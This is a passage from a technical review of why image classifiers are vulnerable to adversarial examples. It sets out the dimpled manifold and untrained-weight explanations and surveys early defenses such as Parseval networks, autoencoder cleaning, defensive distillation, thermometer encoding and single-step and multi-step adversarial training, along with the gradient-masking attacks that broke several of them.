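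Some adversarial examples lie on the manifold. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) describes an earlier study that approximated the manifold with a generative model. The study's adversarial examples typically left the manifold, and the researchers identified the ones they found on it as ordinary generalization errors.

### The dimpled manifold model

In the boundary-tilting account, the boundary crosses the data at an angle. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that a deep network's boundary instead lies almost flat along the entire data manifold, with shallow dimples that take it just below the images of one class and just above those of the other.

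They compared training to hammering a sheet of metal. The boundary starts in a random position, and each mislabelled image pushes it a little. Most pushes move it toward the manifold until it lies close against it, and later pushes form the dimples. The dimples can stay shallow, which makes them easier to learn, if the network's scores change steeply perpendicular to the manifold, because a small bump is then enough to give each image a confident label. But the steep slope also means that a tiny perpendicular step changes the label. Such a step does not lead toward the other class, which would explain why a perturbation that changes an image's label from cat to guacamole does not look like guacamole.

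The model also explains the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues geometrically. Suppose the boundary runs a distance ε below the cats and ε above everything else. An attack moves each cat down by 2ε and each other image up by 2ε, and the researchers label the results "not cat" and "cat". A second network trained on these images has to place its boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised images. Its boundary therefore ends up about where the first network's was, and it labels the original cats correctly.

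To test whether perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold, Shamir and colleagues approximated the manifold around each image with an autoencoder. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its part along the manifold. They also compared unrestricted attacks with attacks that had to stay on the manifold or leave it at a right angle. The last two columns give the perturbation length each restricted attack needed, relative to the unrestricted attack.

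| Images | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio measured | Attack along the manifold | Attack perpendicular to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 | 1.01 |
| ImageNet | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 | 1.02 |

The attacks mostly leave the manifold, but almost any direction would. If the manifold has k of the n dimensions, a random vector is √(n/k) times as long as its part along the manifold, which gives the figures in the first column. The perturbations avoided the manifold more than a random vector does only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST they followed it considerably more. The rule of Fawzi and colleagues for random subspaces predicts that an attack restricted to the manifold must be 4.9 to 7 times as long as an unrestricted one, and an attack perpendicular to it only 1% to 2% longer. The measurements for photographs are close to that. A boundary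 that faced a random direction, with no tendency to lie close to the manifold, would give similar results.

Shamir and colleagues noted that their autoencoders may overestimate k, which would make the measured ratios too low. Their stronger evidence came from artificial images whose manifold they knew exactly. The manifolds had 128 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, where a random direction has a ratio of 4.9. On two curved manifolds the measured ratios were 33 and 18, so those networks were far more sensitive to steps off the manifold than to steps along it. On a flat manifold with a linear rule for the labels, the ratio was 1.0001, so the attack stayed on the manifold.

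The appearance of the restricted perturbations supports part of the model. Perturbations along the manifold were meaningful to people, such as a loop added to a 7 to make it a 9, or grass turned blue to make a plane look like a ship, while the perpendicular ones looked like noise. In a later version of the paper, Shamir and colleagues link the perpendicular directions to the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues. They also measured the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet50 during training. The distance fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as they expected if clinging comes first and dimpling second. But it was already small before training, which the theorems about random networks also predict. They did not explain why perturbations transfer between models, but hoped that the shared shape of the image manifold would help explain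 it.

### Weights that training never touches

Two years later, Melamed, who had worked on the dimpled manifold model, took part in a proof that gives a different reason for the sensitivity off the manifold. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network

f(x) = Σ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ·x)

with m hidden units and d inputs, whose training data all lie in a flat subspace. Gradient descent changes each weight vector wᵢ only by adding multiples of training images. Those images have no component perpendicular to the subspace, so the perpendicular part of every weight vector keeps its random starting value. The network has learned nothing about those directions, yet it still responds to them.

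If ℓ of the d directions are perpendicular to the data and k of the m units are active at an image, the perpendicular part of the input gradient almost certainly has a length of at least

√( kℓ / (2md) ).

With half of the units active and nearly all directions perpendicular to the data, this is about 0.5, however many inputs there are. The network's scores on the images nearest the boundary grow only slowly with d, because training practically stops once the network labels those images confidently. The length of an image grows like √d, so a perpendicular perturbation can be very short compared with the image.

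A steep slope at one point does not guarantee that the label changes, so Melamed and colleagues also constructed a perturbation that provably changes it. The perturbation is the same for every image except for its sign and length. It is the sum of the untrained parts of the weights, with signs that strengthen the units for the wrong label and weaken the others. The proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d). This allows at most three hidden units for inputs the size of MNIST digits, and about 200 for photographs with 150,528 inputs. Melamed and colleagues consider this a limitation of their technique.

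To test a remedy that the explanation suggests, they trained three-layer networks with smaller starting weights in the first layer, using MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and points from an artificial sphere. Attacks off the subspace and unrestricted attacks then needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the subspace were almost unaffected. L2 regularization also helps, because it shrinks the untrained weights at every step and the training data don't restore them. Tanay and Griffin described a different benefit. Their support vector machines never tilted toward directions without variance, and regularization helped by keeping them from fitting noisy images. Weight decay may provide both benefits in a deep network.

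The proof also weakens the dimpled manifold model's explanation of its own flat case. Shamir and colleagues attributed the ratio of 1.0001 to the lack of any advantage in going off a flat manifold. But according to the proof, a network is sensitive off a flat subspace whether or not the sensitivity helps it. Both results can hold if the slope along the manifold was much steeper than the leftover slope across it.

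Real images do not lie exactly in a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues calculated that 95% of the variance lies in 153 directions for MNIST and 216 for CIFAR-10. The remaining directions still have some variance, so training can slowly change the weights in those directions. Melamed and colleagues left curved manifolds as an open problem.

### Measurements from 2026

Paiton and colleagues compared the decision boundaries near CIFAR-10 images across networks and training methods. The training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. This fits the tilting account's central claim that accuracy is a poor guide to how close the boundary is. For an ordinarily trained network, even perturbations along the 50th perpendicular adversarial direction were hard to see, as expected if many directions lead off the data.

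Paiton and colleagues' results fit the dimpled manifold model less well. In that model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the boundary has to turn more sharply around them. They found that adversarial training moved the boundary further away but made it flatter, both between test images and near adversarial examples. They measured curvature at individual points, so they did not trace the outline of any dimple.

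*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* compares the dimension of the data with the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a category. Natural CIFAR-10 images of one category vary in only about 10 or 20 dimensions, depending on the method, while an ordinary network's region has 3,060. For CLIP, the region's dimension was just as high for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Across 18 networks of varying robustness, those with lower-dimensional regions were harder to fool, and their regions lay further from a given image.

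These figures support the premise that data are low-dimensional and the regions a network assigns to each category are not. However, the researchers collected the images for each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident. If a network is easy to fool, a small change is enough, and the images remain nearly as varied as the noise. The high dimension may therefore be partly a result of the network's fragility rather than a cause of it.

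## How did the explanations shape the first defenses?

Tanay and Griffin's account pointed to better regularization as a remedy, but by 2016 researchers had already built defenses on the two older explanations. Some designers said which explanation they were following, and in other cases later readers made the connection.

### Searching for the network's worst mistakes

Szegedy and colleagues described the first defense in the same passage of their 2013 paper that introduced the word "pockets". Engineers already trained image classifiers on slightly distorted copies of the training images. Szegedy and colleagues thought this was inefficient, because the copies are highly correlated and the distortions stay the same throughout training. If random sampling seldom hits a pocket, searching for the network's errors should produce more useful training images. They compared this to hard-negative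 mining, in which engineers find the training images that the current model gets badly wrong and emphasize them in the next round.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reports an early test of training on adversarial examples, using an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The training data combined the original training set with a pool of adversarial examples, a random part of which was continually replaced with new ones. Test error fell below 1.2%, compared with about 1.6% for a network of this size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training. The pool helped only when the outputs of each layer were also adversarially altered and used to train the layers above.

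They reported only the error on unaltered digits, so the experiment shows that training on adversarial examples can make a network more accurate, but not that it makes the network harder to fool.

### Limiting the steepness of each layer

Szegedy and colleagues also suggested penalizing each layer's Lipschitz bound, hoping to reduce errors on new images, but they did not test this. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned the suggestion into a working method and credited the 2013 paper with the idea. They also wrote that both the 2013 and 2014 papers attributed adversarial examples to "high local variations". That describes the 2013 paper's instability argument well but fits the 2014 paper less well, since a linear function changes at the same rate everywhere.

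In a Parseval network, each hidden layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1. The bounds for AlexNet's layers multiplied to about 793,000, but bounds of 1 multiply to 1 however many layers there are. Only the final layer can then make the scores change sharply with small changes in the input, and ordinary weight decay limits that layer's weights.

To keep a weight matrix W near the limit, Cisse and colleagues corrected it after every training step:

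W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s of the matrix to s + βs(1 − s²), which is closer to 1. With β = 0.1, a singular value of 1.5 becomes 1.31 and one of 0.5 becomes 0.54. The experiments used much smaller corrections, with β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10.

Residual networks needed another change because they add a layer's input to its output. If the input and output can each move by a distance d, their sum can move by 2d. Parseval networks take a weighted average instead, which moves by at most d.

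The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns are for images changed by FGSM, where the L2 length of the change is about 1% and 2% of the image's length.

| Network | Unaltered photographs | FGSM, 1% | FGSM, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, trained on single-step adversarial examples | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
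| Parseval, trained on single-step adversarial examples | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Under the smaller change, the Lipschitz limit added 5 percentage points of accuracy and training on adversarial examples added 10. Under the larger change, they added 2 and 18 points, respectively. But Cisse and colleagues attacked the networks only with FGSM, which favors networks trained on similar examples.

Serban and colleagues contrasted the Parseval results with other researchers' finding that the 2013 bound may be loose. Both can be true, because a network's true steepness cannot exceed even a loose bound, so lowering the bound to 1 keeps the steepness at most 1. Engineers still design networks this way, and *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) covers Parseval networks.

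### Cleaning the image before classifying it

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, assumed at first that the mislabelled regions were small and localized, as the pocket explanation implies. If so, a little noise or blurring should push an adversarial image out of its region. Neither came close to undoing the attack. Wide blurring cut a convolutional network's error on adversarial MNIST digits from 100% to 44%, but it raised the error on unaltered digits from 0.9% to 4%. They concluded that the regions were relatively large, so their failed defense was early evidence against tiny pockets.

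They next trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and to leave unaltered digits unchanged. With the autoencoder in front of them, the classifiers misread only 2% to 3% of the digits altered to fool them. The autoencoder also cleaned digits that fooled networks it had not trained against, with an error of at most 9.2%.

But an autoencoder and a classifier together form one longer network, and an attacker can compute the input gradient of the combined network. When Gu and Rigazio did so, they needed only about half the distortion required to fool the classifier alone. They attributed this to blind spots in the autoencoder, which had been trained without knowledge of the classification task.

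| Network (MNIST) | Distortion needed, original | With an autoencoder in front | With a contractive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 100 and 100 | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| Layers of 200 and 200 | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Softmax on an autoencoder, 400 | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The last column is for their second proposal, the deep contractive network, which trains the whole classifier at once with the loss

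loss(x, y) + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖,

where hⱼ is the list of outputs of layer j. Each added term measures how strongly a layer responds to small changes in the layer below. The penalty applies only at the training images, whereas a Lipschitz bound covers every possible input. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) calls this perhaps one of the earliest defenses.

The penalty raised the distortion an attacker needed by 8% to 27%, but the attack still succeeded on every digit. Training with random noise in every layer achieved much of the same gain with less computation. In the network with 200-unit layers, it raised the distortion from 0.087 to 0.099, compared with 0.102 for the penalty. Gu and Rigazio saw no significant loss of accuracy from the penalty, though the test error of one network rose from 1.8% to 2.3%. Serban and colleagues describe the method as trading accuracy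 for robustness.

Two defenses from 2018 were based more literally on the idea of low probability. PixelDefend argued that adversarial examples lie mainly where natural images are improbable. It used a generative model to replace each input with the most probable image it could find nearby. Defense-GAN similarly replaced each input with a close match from an image generator.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. Because a cleaned image looks nearly the same as the input, their attack could run the cleaning step as usual to get the network's answer but use a simple approximation of that step to calculate the gradient. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell from a reported 46% to 9%. Against Defense-GAN on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 45% of the images. They also found adversarial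 examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, which even a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged.

### Training on a single gradient step

The linearity explanation led Goodfellow and colleagues to a cheaper version of the 2013 pool. With FGSM in place of the slow L-BFGS search, they could make new adversarial examples at every training step. They trained maxout networks on the average of two losses:

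½ J(x) + ½ J(x + ε sign(∇ₓJ(x))).

They expected this to help only models that, unlike linear ones, can keep their output nearly constant around each training image. So their remedy for excessive linearity was to train a network to use the nonlinearity it already had.

Adversarial training reduced the network's error on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. To achieve this, the layers were enlarged from 240 units to 1,600, and the error on adversarial examples was used to decide when to stop training. The error on unaltered test digits also fell, from 0.94% to an average of 0.78%. When the trained network misclassified an altered digit, it was still 81.4% confident on average.

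Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether training on random noise would work as well as adversarial training. They trained one network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another on digits with each pixel changed by a random amount between −ε and ε. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the FGSM examples, about as many as a network trained without noise. The researchers explained that noise with an average of zero does not change a linear score on average, so it seldom makes a training image harder to classify.

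### When the gradient misleads the attacker

In the 2014 results, FGSM examples made for the original network fooled the adversarially trained one in 19.6% of cases, slightly more often than examples made for the trained network itself. This hinted at a problem, because an attacker who knows a network should do at least as well as one who does not.

When Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio applied single-step adversarial training to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), their network was at first more accurate on FGSM examples than on unaltered photographs. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate the perturbation, and they concluded that the network had learned to recognize the resulting pattern, an effect they called label leaking. To avoid it, they used single steps toward the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

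The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one when each pixel is changed by up to 16 of the 255 brightness steps.

| Photographs | Ordinary network | Trained on single steps |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step toward the least likely label | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely label | 0.7% | 1.5% |

The trained network had become almost immune to one step and was practically defenseless against many.

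Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, explained why single-step training can fail to make a network robust. The training requires only that the loss be low after one gradient step. A network can achieve this by becoming robust, so that no permitted change raises its loss much. It can also achieve this if its loss surface bends sharply close to each training image, so that the gradient there points in a harmless direction.

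Suppose that brightening one pixel by 0.05 would fool a network, but the loss dips slightly over the first 0.001 of that change. The gradient at the original image then favors darkening the pixel. FGSM darkens it by the full 0.05 and fails to fool the network, even though the brightened image still would. This is called gradient masking, in which adversarial examples remain close to the original image but the gradient no longer points toward them.

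Tramèr and colleagues measured the effect in the ImageNet network of Kurakin and colleagues. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached on an ordinary network, and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The average length of the gradient had grown from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss surface had not simply become flat.

Taking a small random step before the gradient step was enough to escape the bend and made the attack much stronger. Examples made for other models also worked better than direct attacks. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of the single-step examples made for it, but 36.3% of those made for an ordinary network of a related design. Tramèr and colleagues therefore trained new networks on examples made for other, fixed networks, whose gradients the training could not distort. One of the new networks won the first round of a 2017 competition in which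 attackers could not inspect the defending network.

Defensive distillation failed in a related way. Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2015 to make a network's output less sensitive to its input, an aim closer to the instability argument of 2013 than to the linearity explanation. They trained a first network with its scores divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before softmax. They then trained a second network at the same temperature to reproduce the first one's probabilities, and set T back to 1 for use. The second network learns large scores to compensate for the division. When the division is removed, softmax gives the top label a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient of the loss shrinks to almost nothing.

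But multiplying all the scores by a constant does not move the decision boundary. In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked the scores instead of the softmax probabilities and fooled distilled networks about as easily as ordinary ones.

### Breaking the linearity on purpose

After the 2014 linearity explanation, other researchers tried to make networks less linear. Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried this with RBF networks and other quadratic models, which were hard to train. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a later attempt that used highly nonlinear activation functions, but other researchers soon attacked it successfully.

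The best-known attempt, *Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018), changed the input instead of the network, replacing each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000 because it exceeds the first six thresholds. Goodfellow was a co-author, and a workshop version of the paper gives the aim as breaking networks' linear extrapolation.

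A linear layer can only multiply an ordinary pixel by a weight, so the pixel's effect is proportional to its brightness. In the encoded version, each level has its own weight, so the effect can rise, fall or stay flat as the pixel brightens. A brightness change of 0.031 also crosses at most one of ten evenly spaced thresholds, and usually none.

The encoded input jumps between fixed values, so it has no useful gradient. Buckman and colleagues designed a multi-step attack for this encoding and used it in adversarial training. They reported 79.16% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, up from 50% for the best earlier defense.

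Athalye and colleagues replaced the jumps with slopes when they calculated the gradient. With changes of up to 0.031 per pixel, their attack reduced the accuracy of a network with thermometer encoding alone to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained version to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept accuracy at 47%. They concluded that the encoding had mainly deprived attackers of a usable gradient, although its designers had intended it to remove the linearity. Of the nine defenses they examined from one 2018 conference, seven relied on obstructing the gradient in this way, and they broke six of those completely and one partly.

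### Training on many steps

A paper that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 gave adversarial training the form that has lasted. They chose the network's weights to minimize

average over images of [ max over permitted δ of loss(x + δ, y) ].

The inner part is the attacker's search for the most damaging permitted perturbation δ. Mądry and colleagues solved it approximately with projected gradient descent. A bend in the loss surface close to the image can send the first step or two in the wrong direction, but the later steps start beyond it, so training can no longer succeed just by distorting the gradient at the image.

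Kurakin and colleagues had already tried training on multi-step examples on ImageNet but found no benefit, and suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later applied it to ImageNet.

Each additional step requires another pass of backpropagation, so researchers kept returning to single-step training. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) shows that early in this training, FGSM raises the network's loss about as much as a multi-step attack does. Later the two diverge, because the loss surface develops a sharp bend near the images. Other researchers working on fast training in 2020 named the sudden form of this failure catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy against multi-step attacks quickly falls to nearly zero, while accuracy against single-step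 attacks stays high. Tramèr and colleagues had explained this failure three years earlier.

Multi-step training has held up much better. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate its reported robustness, and they measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 brightness steps. By 2024, much larger networks trained with additional computer-generated images had raised the best accuracy under attacks of that size to about 74%, compared with more than 95% for ordinary networks on unaltered photographs. Athalye and colleagues also noted that training only on max-norm perturbations gives limited robustness under other measures.

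### Can a defense confirm an explanation?

Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, found neither an efficient defense nor a fully accepted explanation. Progress on defenses does not necessarily reveal the cause, because different explanations can lead to the same defense. The pocket explanation led Szegedy and colleagues to train on adversarial examples, and linearity led Goodfellow and colleagues to do the same. This training should also help under the boundary-tilting explanation, because adversarial examples close to the data would push the tilted boundary away. The failure of training on random noise does not distinguish the explanations either, since noise is unlikely to land in a small pocket or to cross a distant flat boundary.

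Success on MNIST is especially hard to interpret. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding every pixel to black or white makes networks about as robust as adversarial training does. Because nearly every pixel in these digits is either ink or background, rounding removes most small changes regardless of why the unprotected network is fragile.

The failed defenses are more informative. After single-step training, the loss curved so sharply near the images that its linear approximation was nearly useless, yet the networks were still easy to fool, so curvature alone does not protect a network. The networks of Croce and colleagues became more robust when training enlarged their linear regions, and Paiton and colleagues found in 2026 that adversarial training makes the decision boundary flatter. These results count against the advice to make networks less linear, but they are compatible with another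 claim from 2014, that a network needs enough capacity to stay nearly constant around each image. Kurakin and colleagues found that larger networks of the same design tended to be more robust.

The errors that remain after successful adversarial training are another clue. The blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes how Mądry and colleagues attacked their own robust MNIST network. To change the network's classification of a 9, the attack had to delete part of the loop, which left a 7 or a 4.

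The post also describes an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who attacked robust ImageNet networks with changes of up to 30 in L2 length, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet photographs. The altered photographs also changed what people reported seeing, while random changes of the same length did not. The explanation by Ilyas and colleagues predicts this, because a network that can no longer use fragile patterns has to rely on patterns that people use too. A commenter on the post objected that adversarial training only reduces a network's use of certain features without repairing whatever led it to rely on them.
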